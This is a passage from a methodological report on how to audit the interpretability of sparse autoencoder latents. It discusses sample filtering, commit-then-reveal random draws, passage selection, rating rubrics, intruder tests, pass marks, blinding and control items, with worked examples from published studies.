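The dense stratum hardly affects a per-latent rate. Even if all 20 of its latents were uninterpretable, the rate for the frame would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. They are worth rating because they are active on so much of the text an auditor reads, so their results belong on a separate line.

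### Filtering before the draw

A random sample describes only the latents it was drawn from. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) introduce an autoencoder trained on activations from several layers, using whichever layer matters most for predicting each next token. Its dictionary has 16,384 latents, 99.8% of which fired at least once on their evaluation text. Before scoring, they ran ten million tokens through the model and kept only latents with activations above 15 and at least four active contexts. That left 5,319, which they call "interpretable features". They drew 100 of these uniformly at random, and GPT-4o scored each from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activations were. The average was 4.44, compared with 4.15 for a standard autoencoder of the same size, whose filtered pool contained 2,916 latents.

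The draw was fair, but the pools make up only 32% of one dictionary and 18% of the other. The filter also measures how strongly and how often a latent fires, not whether anyone can tell what it means. It therefore can't support a developer's claim that the count of 5,319 is a number of interpretable latents.

The excluded latents could have scored anything from 1 to 5, so the average for the whole dictionary could be between 2.1 and 4.8 for ScopeSAE and between 1.6 and 4.8 for the standard one. There is no reason to expect the extremes of either range, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so the scores don't show which dictionary is clearer as a whole. They do support a narrower claim, that among latents that fire strongly in several contexts, ScopeSAE's are somewhat more consistent according to GPT-4o. That comparison is reasonable because the same filter was applied to both dictionaries.

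The Boltz-1 study shows how much a filter can change the pass rate when the latents and the judge stay the same. In the full panel, 12% of latents passed, compared with 53% of those that recurred most reliably across training runs and 56% of those that fired mainly on one kind of amino acid. The study sensibly proposes these filters as ways to save money on evaluation. The recurrence filter also changed which kinds of latents passed. Five of the passing latents in the full panel respond to functional sites in proteins, such as zinc-binding sites, and the filter kept only one of them.

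### Automated tests that discard latents

Automated tests can reintroduce substitution after the draw, because many need a minimum number of passages per latent. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, scores an explanation on 14 passages: two with the latent's strongest activations, two from a sample weighted by activation strength, and ten random ones. Writing the explanation takes more passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025) describes the full requirement as 12 separate passages around the strongest activations and seven drawn from weaker ones, which a latent that fired only ten times in the test corpus can't supply.

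Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, followed this protocol to test whether latents that switch off when an adjective is added to a noun are less interpretable than latents that stay on. They discarded any latent that had no activations left after they set aside its strongest ones, so they collected more than 100 candidates per group to make sure 100 would remain. The comparison is fair because every group went through the same process. But they also scored a group of latents sampled at random from the dictionary, and that group's average describes only the latents that fire often enough to pass this filter, not the whole dictionary.

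Other tests need even more activating passages. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* draws the four activating passages in each trial from a single tenth of the latent's activation range, so covering the whole range once requires 40. In one set of experiments in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) scored each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range. They also counted how often each latent fired in a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the open model Gemma 2 9B. Over ten million tokens, 15% of the latents never fired, and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. Requiring 100 activating passages would exclude all the latents that never fired and probably many of those that fired no more than 200 times.

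If an automated test needs a minimum number of passages per latent, the tester should keep the original sample, run the test on every latent that has enough passages, and report how many have too few. People can often rate a latent from a handful of passages, so they may still be able to rate some of the latents that the test drops.

### A draw that an outsider can verify

The developer of a closed model holds the dictionary and may be the only party able to draw the sample. If the developer gives an auditor a list of 100 latents and says that software picked them at random, the auditor can't tell whether it was the first list the software produced or the fiftieth.

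A developer can still choose its sample even if it publishes the seed, which is the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sample, so the developer could try many seeds in private and publish the one with the best result. It would need a rough idea of which latents will pass, but automated scores can provide one. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, detection scoring on 16,384 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs less than $100. If 60% of all the latents would pass, a random sample of 100 contains 70 or more passes about 2.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 seeds gives such a sample is about 92%.

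To prevent this, the developer commits to everything that affects the draw before the seed exists. It does so with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Publishing a dictionary's fingerprint therefore commits the developer to that dictionary without revealing it. The seed then comes from a public source that the developer can't control or predict, such as drand, a service that several organisations run jointly to publish a new random value at regular intervals.

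```
# 1. Developer, before the seed exists
frame = list of latent indices, with the stratum of each
publish frame
publish SHA256(dictionary_file)
publish SHA256(frame_file)
publish SHA256(dashboard[i]) for every latent i in frame
publish protocol: corpus, cut-offs, rubric, sample size n[h] per stratum
publish which future beacon value will be the seed

# 2. Anyone, once the beacon has produced that value
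seed = the announced beacon value
check the frame file against its published hash
for each stratum h:
    for each latent i in h:
        key[i] = SHA256(seed + ":" + i)
    sort the latents in h by key, smallest first
    sample[h] = the first n[h] latents in that order

# 3. Auditor
obtain the dashboard of every latent in the sample
check each dashboard against its published hash
rate all of them and replace none
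```

The keys behave like independent random numbers, so every ordering of the latents is equally likely. Anyone with the frame and the seed can repeat the calculation on a laptop and get the same list. The protocol has to state exactly how to write the seed and the index, since "42" and "00042" have different hashes. A simple random sample is the same procedure with a single stratum. If the protocol allows for a larger sample later, the auditor continues down the same list, but does not use the 101st latent to replace one that turns out to be unratable.

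Election officials use public seeds for the same reason. In a risk-limiting audit, they check a reported result by examining a random sample of paper ballots by hand. Colorado ran the first such statewide audits in 2017. Counties there first submit a list of where every ballot is stored and a record of how the machines read each one, with hashes of the files. State officials then roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to produce a 20-digit seed, and software turns the seed into a list of ballots to retrieve. Observers can repeat the calculation. An official who wanted to hide a miscount would have to alter the records before knowing which ballots would be in the sample.

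A developer could still register several commitments and later mention only the one that turned out well, so each commitment should name its audit, and the auditor should accept only one. Once the seed is public, the developer can also work out the sample before handing anything over and, if it dislikes the result, report a technical fault and ask for a new draw. The fault may be real, so a second draw is sometimes justified, but the auditor should publish the first list and the reason for abandoning it.

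### What the developer can still influence

A verifiable draw settles which latents the raters judge. The developer still controls the corpus, the dashboards and the choice of dictionary.

The corpus determines which latents are in the frame and which passages are available for each. With the Gemma dictionary, Paulo and colleagues found that switching to text closer to the training data cut the share of latents that never fired from 15% to 1%, a difference of about 18,000 latents. Keeping the original text but processing it in extracts of 1,024 tokens instead of 256 cut the share to 5%. A developer who tried several corpora could choose the one whose frame gave the most favourable rate.

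Raters see only what the dashboard shows of each latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, people picked out the passage that didn't belong 65% of the time on average, but 78% of the time when the other passages came from the top tenth of the activation range. A developer could therefore get better ratings by showing only strong activations, without altering any passage.

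The choice of dictionary matters because training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce different latents. The Boltz-1 study compared three such runs. Of the latents that best matched a particular amino acid, 56% had a counterpart in both of the other runs, compared with about 15% of the latents that matched functional annotations. A developer could train ten dictionaries and submit the best one. A fresh random sample would still give a fair estimate for that dictionary, which may be all its users need, but the estimate would overstate what the training method usually achieves.

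An auditor's access determines what they can check. With full access, they can run the model and the dictionary themselves, perhaps on the developer's premises. With hosted access, they send text to the developer's service and receive the latent activations. With dashboard-only access, they see only the finished pages.

| | Full access | Hosted access | Dashboard-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Recount densities on text the auditor chooses, and rebuild the frame | Send the auditor's own text and compare the densities with the developer's file | Ask which corpus it was, and look for the displayed passages in it |
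| Dashboards | Regenerate every page in the sample | Resubmit the passages from a random subset of pages, and send new text to look for firings that the pages leave out | Compare each page with the hash published before the draw |
| Dictionary | Hash the weights, and rate a small sample from the developer's other dictionaries | Record activations on private texts before the seed appears, then repeat afterwards | Ask for a signed list of all dictionaries trained on the same layer |

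Under hosted access, the auditor can often catch altered dashboards by checking only some of them. If the developer has altered 10 of the 100 sampled pages, and the auditor waits until all the pages have arrived before picking 20 at random to test, the chance of picking at least one altered page is about 90%. The test must also be able to expose the alteration. The auditor can detect an invented activation by resubmitting the displayed passages, but needs new text to detect that the developer left out passages that don't fit.

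The private texts in the bottom row of the table show whether the dictionary behind the service changed between the two tests, but not whether it matches the published hash. Checking the hash requires the weights. A developer who doesn't want to give them to the auditor could let a third party compute the hash.

Dashboard-only access is much weaker. The hashes show that the developer made every page before it knew which ones the raters would see, so it couldn't have polished just the sampled ones. They don't show that the pages are accurate or complete, and a developer that chose flattering examples for every page would pass the check. The auditor should therefore report the result as a rate for the developer's dashboards.

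If a developer publishes a page for every latent, an auditor can draw the sample without the developer's help. Bricken and colleagues put dashboards online for every latent in 90 dictionaries and added an option to sort them at random, so that readers could take an unbiased sample and repeat the rating experiment themselves. An auditor using a site like this doesn't have to rely on its random sort. They can apply a public seed to the full list of latents and open the pages it selects, and they can do the same for the dictionaries that the developer chose not to feature.

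## What the rater sees and how a latent is scored

A latent in the sample may fire on tens of thousands of passages, but a rater has time to read perhaps twenty. The tester has to choose which twenty, decide what the rater does with them, and set a passing score. Each of these choices can change the interpretability rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same latents and raters.

### Choosing the passages

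The simplest method is to show the passages with the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each latent in their paper with examples from its 20 strongest activations and link to a larger random set. A tester can also divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into intervals of equal width and take the same number of passages from each. A third method is to sort all the nonzero activations by strength, split them into deciles (ten groups of equal size), and take the same number from each.

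Equal-width intervals and deciles sound similar, but they give very different samples, because weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones. Consider an invented latent with the label "lighthouses", which fires 10,000 times in the test corpus and has a maximum activation of 10:

| Activation | Firings | Average activation | Share about lighthouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,650 | 0.7 | 30% |
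| 2–4 | 1,170 | 2.7 | 60% |
| 4–6 | 155 | 4.7 | 90% |
| 6–8 | 21 | 6.7 | 100% |
| 8–10 | 4 | 8.7 | 100% |

If the tester takes a share $w_b$ of the passages from band $b$, and a share $m_b$ of that band fits the label, the rater can expect the label to fit a share

$$M = \sum_b w_b\, m_b$$

of what is on the page. The 20 strongest passages are all about lighthouses. Four passages from each of the five bands would include about 15 that fit (76%). Two from each decile would include about seven (35%), which matches the share among all firings. A rater could reasonably call this latent clear, mostly clear or mixed, depending only on the method. Even the top decile is less clean than it sounds. It contains 1,000 firings, of which 820 come from the 2–4 band, so only about two-thirds of it concerns lighthouses.

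Deciles suit someone who sees a latent firing and wants to know whether its label applies. Equal-width intervals better show how the latent's meaning changes with activation strength, because they guarantee some passages from the rare upper end. A dashboard that uses equal-width intervals should print the number of firings beside each one. Otherwise, readers will assume that the top interval is as typical as the bottom one.

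Passage length can also affect the rating. The dashboards of Bricken and colleagues show four tokens on each side of the token in question. A rater can recognise Arabic script from those nine tokens, but a latent that tracks the subject of a whole document could look random.

### Patterns that vanish in another corpus

The worry that strongly activating examples mislead is older than sparse autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, by collecting the sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a Wikipedia-based set gave dated historical events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who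 used only one of these datasets would have formed a confident but incomplete account of the neuron.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from but not how the researchers had picked the sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also both found one in 27 of 33 sets that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary combination of neurons). Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

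Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from each corpus occupy their own region, and neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to come from the same neighbourhood and share some property, whether or not the direction encodes it.

This illusion appears when someone changes the corpus, whereas the lighthouse problem appears when they read further down the activation range. A tester has to guard against both. The 2021 percentages don't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders, because the study ranked whole sentences along directions that are never off, while a latent is inactive on most text. But the result for random directions shows that a pattern in ten strong examples is weak evidence of meaning. A tester can reduce the risk by taking passages from at least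 two dissimilar corpora and checking whether one explanation covers them all.

### What the Golden Gate Bridge latent usually fires on

The best-known dispute about weak activations is over the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 of the latent's activations for how well the text matched the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

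*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reads the published graph differently. It argues that at the latent's median activation, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure, so naming the latent after the bridge is like calling water "the drowning liquid". This becomes a practical problem when someone uses a latent as an alarm. A system that shuts down a model whenever a "code error" latent fires would produce many false alarms, because that latent also fires on code without errors. With a higher threshold, the system would produce fewer false alarms but miss some real errors.

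A co-author of the critic gave the usual reply, that strong activations affect the output most, and proposed dividing the sum of the activations that fit the label by the sum of all activations. This raises the lighthouse latent's score from 35%, when every firing counts equally, to 45%, so most of its activation still doesn't fit the label. The co-author also accepted that the model may use weak activations in other computations. The critic then suggested ignoring any activation below about half of a latent's maximum, which would make the lighthouse latent look excellent but discard more than 98% of its firings.

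How much activation strength should count in scoring a latent depends partly on the model. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so strong activations clearly matter more. They say that extending this claim to larger models rests on conjecture.

Weak firings that seem wrong may also be right. Bricken and colleagues checked a DNA latent against an automatic test that accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, C, G and T. In all but two of the examples where the latent and the test disagreed, the latent had fired on real DNA that the test missed, such as triplets separated by spaces. A rater whose explanation is too narrow can likewise mark correct firings as wrong.

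The critic's figures are rough, but the objection to the name is sound. "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the latent's strong activations, and a rater who saw only those could not know how the latent behaves the rest of the time.

### The 2023 blind rating study

Bricken and colleagues designed their rating study to correct this fault in their earlier work, which had relied mostly on the strongest examples. They point out that many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have only one when a reader sees just the top of the activation range. They therefore divided each range into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them.

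Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored a random set of latents and neurons blind, using a rubric he wrote with Nick Turner. He scored 412 activation intervals across 162 latents and neurons. For each latent or neuron, he formed one interpretation from the whole activation range and the next tokens it made more likely, then judged each interval against that interpretation.

The rubric has six steps:

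1. Form an interpretation from the activations in all intervals and the promoted tokens.
2. Rate confidence in this interpretation from 0 to 3.
3. Rate how consistent the highlighted, high-activation tokens are with it from 0 to 5.
4. Rate how consistent the promoted tokens are with it from 0 to 3.
5. If some promoted tokens don't fit, give 1 point if their effects are clearly separated in size from those of the tokens that do. Otherwise, give 0.
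6. Rate how specific the interpretation is from 0 to 3.

The available points add up to 15, but a latent can score at most 14, because step 5 applies only when step 4 earns less than full marks.

The median latent interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues describe a score above 8 as "very subjectively" quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations were more consistent with the interpretations than those with weaker ones. They suggest this may be because a latent's direction lies at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would show up mainly at low activations.

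The gap between latents and neurons is too large to be explained by small differences in scoring. But the study doesn't give an interpretability rate. A median of 12 means that at least half of the latent intervals scored 12 or more, but it gives little information about the rest. The study also scored intervals rather than whole latents, and intervals of equal width heavily overrepresent rare, strong activations.

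### Scoring one latent on the rubric

A hypothetical latent fires on "350" in "bake at 350 degrees". After reading examples from the whole activation range, the rater describes it as "oven temperatures in recipes". In the top interval, every highlighted token is an oven temperature. In the bottom interval, only about one in five is, and the rest come from speeds, interest rates and weather reports. The latent promotes "degrees" and "°F" strongly, and "mph" and "percent" weakly.

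| Rubric step | Maximum | Top interval | Bottom interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Highlighted tokens fit | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Promoted tokens fit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Clear separation in effect size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The bottom interval scores 9, above the level that Bricken and colleagues call quite interpretable, although most of its tokens contradict the interpretation. Assuming that the rater scores the other steps once per latent, only the 5 points for highlighted tokens depend on the interval. An interval in which no token fits the interpretation would therefore still score 9 if the latent got full marks on the other steps. A tester who uses this rubric should report the score for highlighted tokens separately, and could set a minimum for it as well as for the total.

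The score also depends on how specific the interpretation is. Suppose the rater had written "numbers followed by a unit". The highlighted tokens might then score 5 at the top of the range and 4 at the bottom, the promoted tokens 3 and confidence 3, but specificity would fall to 1, giving totals of 12 and 11. The original interpretation describes the strong activations better, but this one covers more of the range. Both would pass a mark of 8, so readers need to see the written interpretation with the score to know what passed.

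### Three rating tasks

Scoring with the rubric is slow, and the total combines several qualities. In a quicker task, the rater answers yes, maybe or no to whether the latent is interpretable and writes a short explanation. Raters used this format in a blind study of Gated autoencoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. In intruder detection, the rater writes no explanation and only has to find the passage that doesn't belong.

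| | Rubric | Yes, maybe or no | Intruder detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater produces | Several scores and an interpretation | A verdict and an explanation | One choice per trial |
| Score from guessing | Not defined | Not defined | 20% with five passages |
| Covers promoted tokens | Yes | If the dashboard shows them | No |
| Main weakness | A good total can hide a bad interval | Raters may draw the line in different places | The intruder may be too easy to spot |

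A yes/maybe/no result is easy to understand, but the tester has to decide how to count the maybes. If raters say yes to 50 latents out of 100, maybe to 25 and no to 25, the rate is 50% or 75%, depending on whether a maybe counts as interpretable. The tester should decide this before rating starts or publish all three counts. The written explanation makes the verdict easier to check, since another person or a judge model can try the explanation on new passages.

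Intruder detection has a right answer, so the rater's generosity matters much less. It also suits latents with a pattern that people can recognise but struggle to put into words. But a latent that passes still has no label, and an auditor who wants to know what the model is representing will need one. The task also doesn't test whether a latent fires on all the text that fits its pattern, because every passage except the intruder is one it fires on.

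### The 2025 intruder study

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tested intruder detection on four dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Each trial used five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the latent, came from a single decile, and had their active tokens highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activated other latents but not this one, and had a similar number of randomly chosen tokens highlighted.

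The researchers rated 56 latents themselves, about 14 from each dictionary, mostly with 10 to 20 trials per latent. To limit what they could learn from one trial to the next, they mixed up the order of the latents and did not see which decile the passages came from. Their accuracy averaged 65% but varied widely, from above 80% on a third of the latents to below 30% on only one in seven.

The rank correlation of 0.85 between human and model scores comes from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which did the same task with 50 trials per latent. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores (on a slightly different measure, which gave 0.84 for Claude). These results support using a capable model to rank latents, but not to replace people when estimating the rate, because even Claude mostly gave lower scores than people did.

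The study also used the task to test whether a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. All five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different activation decile than the other four. If the latent meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. When four passages came from the top decile and the odd one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. With the deciles reversed, it succeeded only about 13% of the time. One plausible explanation is that weak examples are so varied that a strong one doesn't stand out among them.

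This is direct evidence, from many latents rather than one famous case, that weak firings often differ from strong ones. It doesn't mean that weak firings are noise. Accuracy in the ordinary task stayed well above chance in the lowest deciles, and above 75% for the most interpretable latents.

### What an intruder can give away

A rater may find the intruder for reasons largely unrelated to the latent's meaning. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* examined this problem closely, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only judge. Each passage was a stretch of 33 amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

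The highlights could give away the intruder. In the genuine passages, the latent's peak was always in the centre. If the intruder's highlights were placed at random, a rule based on highlight positions alone, without the amino acids, could identify the intruder 80% of the time. The researchers instead copied a highlight pattern onto the intruder from another of the latent's own passages, and the rule then did no better than chance. Random highlights in ordinary text could cause a similar problem, for example if a latent always fires on runs of adjacent tokens.

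The content of the highlights was a bigger problem. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than Claude did (34.3%). Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with this rule. Claude was right in only 15% of the 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common highlighted amino acid as the genuine passages. The prompt may have encouraged Claude to rely on amino acid identity, since it told the judge to start with that. Many latents do respond to a particular amino acid, so these passes are legitimate, but they aren't evidence that the judge recognised anything about the protein's structure or function.

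The same thing could happen with words. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. If a latent fires on "the" in physics texts and the intruder has a random word highlighted, the rater can spot the intruder just by noticing that the word isn't "the". To test whether the latent is specific to physics, the tester needs an intruder with "the" highlighted in a text about something else. The 65% accuracy in the 2025 study may partly reflect easy cases like this.

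A faulty test can also make clear latents look unclear. In the Boltz-1 study, the judge scored 17% on 20 latents already known to track single amino acids when its answers were limited to 16 tokens, and 97% when it had 512 tokens to reason in. Without those known cases, the researchers could easily have concluded that the latents were uninterpretable.

### How the pass mark moves the rate

An interpretability rate needs a yes or no for each latent, so the tester has to set a pass mark. If $a_i$ is the rater's accuracy on latent $i$ and $c$ is the pass mark, the rate among $n$ rated latents is

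$$\hat{R}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i \ge c\right]$$

and it can only fall as $c$ rises. In the 2025 study, a mark just above 80% accuracy would pass about a third of the latents, while a mark of 30% would pass about six in seven. The same raters and trials therefore support a rate of 33% or 86%.

The Boltz-1 study has a similar spread. Of the 141 latents judged, 17 (12%) reached the study's pass mark of 0.5, but 61 (43%) scored significantly better than chance.

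The significance test passes a latent if the judge is right in at least $k$ of $t$ trials, where $k$ is the smallest number for which a guesser would do as well less than 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{t} \binom{t}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\; 0.8^{\,t-j} < 0.05$$

For 42 trials, the median in the study, $k$ is 14, so the judge can be wrong two times out of three and the latent still passes. A mark of 0.5 requires 21 correct answers. The significance threshold also falls as the number of trials grows, from 37.5% for 24 trials to 33% for 42 and about 22% for 1,000. A tester could therefore raise the pass rate by running more trials, without any latent becoming clearer.

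Luck explains little of the gap between the two counts. Even if all 141 latents were meaningless, only about seven would pass at the 5% level on average. Most of the 61 probably have some detectable pattern, but it is often faint or holds for only part of the range. The test supports calling these latents "better than chance", but it can't show that they are "interpretable".

The stricter mark can instead reject a latent whose description is correct. One latent failed with a score of 0.42, but a protein database supported its description, which was about amino acids that hold a zinc ion in place. The latent fired on the relevant amino acids about six times as often at known zinc-binding sites as elsewhere. Passing also doesn't guarantee a correct description. Of the 17 latents that passed, 16 had a testable claim about structural or functional context, and only 11 of those claims held up.

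Latents near the pass mark can pass or fail by chance, especially with few trials. Suppose a rater would find a latent's intruder 40% of the time in the long run. With a pass mark of 0.5, the latent would pass about 37% of ten-trial tests and 12% of 42-trial tests. If many latents lie just below the mark, a short test will overstate the rate.

The right pass mark for "interpretable" depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher looking for latents worth further study may accept 0.4, while an auditor whose conclusions depend on each label may want 0.8 in every decile. The tester should state the mark and the number of trials in the protocol before anyone rates a latent. The tester should also publish every latent's score by decile, so that readers with other purposes can apply their own marks.

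## Blinding, control items and agreement between raters

Even with a clear rubric and a fixed pass mark, raters can lean towards the answer someone hopes for or see patterns that aren't there. Blinding addresses the first problem by hiding anything that could tell raters which answer would be welcome. To address the second, the tester mixes in control items, dashboards that don't show latents from the dictionary under test. Having two people rate the same latents also helps, because their disagreements show how much the ratings depend on the rater.

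### What raters must not know

Raters should not know which dictionary a latent comes from, which layer it reads or which method was used to train it. They also should not know who is paying for the test or what result the sponsor wants. Many latents are borderline, and a rater who expects a new method to do better can score its borderline latents too generously without noticing.

Raters also should not see the developer's explanation of a latent, at least until they have written their own. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes attempts to work out what some latents did by tracing connections inside the model, without first looking at the text that activated them. Seeing that text first could have led the researchers to seek only evidence that fitted it. A rater who reads the label "Golden Gate Bridge" before the passages may likewise look only for evidence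 that fits the label.

A latent's ID number can undo the blinding, because a rater can use it to look up a latent from a public dictionary on Neuronpedia. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each judged 50 latents. For each latent, they read an explanation and chose the text more likely to activate it. The researchers hid the ID numbers, the names of the methods used to generate the explanations, the question numbers and the correct answers.

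*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) offers a good template, although its raters scored a model's written answers rather than latents. The two main raters were volunteers who had no part in the experiments. Each scored the answers in a different random order, without seeing which model or setting had produced them or what score an automated judge had given. An author who was blind to the same details settled the disagreements.

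### How blinding fails

The statistics on a dashboard can reveal which source it came from. One dictionary may have much higher maximum activations than another, and a neuron may be active on 40% of tokens while a typical latent is active on 0.01%. The activation histogram can also reveal the training method. Some designs turn a latent off unless its activation exceeds a threshold, which can leave a gap just above zero that an expert would recognise. The tester should rescale activations to a common range and remove statistics that the rater doesn't need.

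Authors often rate the latents in their own studies, as in the 2023 rubric study, where one author did all the scoring. They know which result they want and may recognise latents from earlier work. Outside raters avoid these problems but may miss patterns in code, mathematics or biology that a specialist would see. The best choice is specialists with no stake in the outcome, or authors and outsiders side by side.

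Showing items in blocks, one dictionary at a time, causes two problems. A rater who works out which dictionary one latent came from knows the source of the whole block. And if the rater becomes stricter during the day, the dictionary shown last is rated more harshly. Giving each rater the items in a separate random order solves both problems.

The tester can check the blinding by blanking out the passages on some dashboards and asking people to guess where each dashboard came from. If they do better than chance, the layout reveals the source. Asking raters to guess after a normal session is less useful, because someone who found a clear meaning in the passages will guess "real latent" and may be right because of that meaning, even if the blinding worked.

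People can score above chance on a control task even when the useful information has been removed. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues examined a common test for image models. Participants see images that activate a unit strongly and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. For the control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating example images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would give 50%, but participants scored 53% for one model and 60% for the other, because they could still rule out an answer using the weakly activating images. The second model scored higher in the original test, 83% to 80%, but its gain over the control was smaller, 23 points to 27.

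Testers also have to decide which raters to exclude. Colin and colleagues decided in advance that participants had to pass four of six practice trials, answer four attention checks correctly and finish in a plausible time. About 440 people took part and 377 qualified. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead screened paid online raters by their record on earlier tasks. Either method is safer than screening raters by the answers being measured. In a study of image latents, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) removed participants who gave missing or very vague explanations for both latents, such as "I don't know". That may be reasonable in a study like this one, where the researchers had picked two clear latents to validate an automated method. But when a study measures what share of latents is interpretable, "I don't know" is a valid result, and removing it would raise the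 measured share.

### Control items

If an auditor tests a single dictionary and every dashboard shows one of its latents, the raters know what they are rating and can't be blinded. A high share of latents rated interpretable could then come from lenient raters rather than an excellent dictionary. The auditor can fix this by adding control items, and should tell raters that some are present but not how many, since a rater who knows that a third of the items are controls may reject a third.

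| Control item | How the tester makes it | What many yeses would suggest | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Shows one of the model's own neurons as if it were a latent | The dictionary adds little to what the neurons already offer | Activity on far more tokens |
| Random direction | Measures activations along an arbitrary direction and sets a threshold | The test rewards patterns that need no trained dictionary | An odd spread of activation strengths |
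| Latent from a random-weight model | Trains an autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights | The patterns come from the text or the model's design, not from what the model learned | A large share of single-word patterns |
| Scrambled dashboard | Fills one page with passages from many unrelated latents | Raters see patterns that aren't there | Highlights that obviously don't belong together |

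Neurons are the most common control items, and they are a useful comparison for someone who would otherwise study neurons. In the manual inspection by Templeton and colleagues, however, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts, so they are easy for a dictionary to beat.

Random directions are a stricter test of the dictionary, but the tester has to build them with care. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a random one of the same size, 131,072 latents. The researchers matched the average number of active latents per input, at about 123 and 128. But the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used for matching. It had one threshold for all its latents, whereas the trained dictionary had a separate threshold for each. Random latents like these would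 make poor control items, since some would have no passages to show and others would stand out by their density. The tester should match each control to a real latent from the sample, setting the control's threshold so that the two have the same density.

Testers should choose controls to match the sampled latents and leave the sample itself unchanged. If they drop real latents because no control matches them, the sample no longer represents the sampling frame. Matching can also skew which latents are studied. An early design in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* matched stable and unstable latents by firing frequency, and as a result the selected latents fell in an uninformative high-frequency band.

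Matching latents by firing rate within each dictionary may not be enough to hide which dictionary they came from either. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had language models rate 25 latents from each of three dictionaries under anonymous IDs, with the same number from each quarter of the dictionary's own range of firing rates. If one dictionary fires more often overall, its latents can still look different. The judges labeled every latent from the standard dictionary and 84% of those from the most compressed one. The 100% rate is hard to interpret without control items, because a judge that labels everything would also produce it.

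### The 2024 study of Gated autoencoders

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the most careful human comparisons. A standard autoencoder uses one calculation to determine both whether a latent is active and how strongly. A Gated autoencoder separates the two, so that the sparsity penalty no longer shrinks the latents' activations. It reconstructed the model's activations better, and the researchers wanted to know whether its latents were as easy to interpret as those of a standard autoencoder.

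They used two open language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and trained dictionaries at three sites in each: the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens; the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both kinds of layer add to. They did this at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, which gave 15 combinations of site and layer in Pythia and 12 in Gemma.

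For Pythia, five raters each judged one Gated and one standard latent for every combination of site and layer, 150 latents in total. For Gemma, seven raters did the same, except that one judged two of each kind, for a total of 192. Raters saw the latents in random order, on dashboards that did not show the dictionary type, site or layer. For each latent, they decided whether some explanation fitted its behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples", wrote the explanation down and chose yes, maybe or no.

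The researchers scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. They then paired each Gated latent with a standard one from the same model, site and layer that the same rater had judged. With $g_j$ and $b_j$ for the two scores in pair $j$, and $m = 171$ pairs, the average difference is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_j - b_j)$$

A generous rater tends to rate both latents in a pair generously, so the effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. The effect of a hard-to-interpret layer also largely cancels out, which mattered here because ratings for Gemma varied clearly between layers (p = 0.003).

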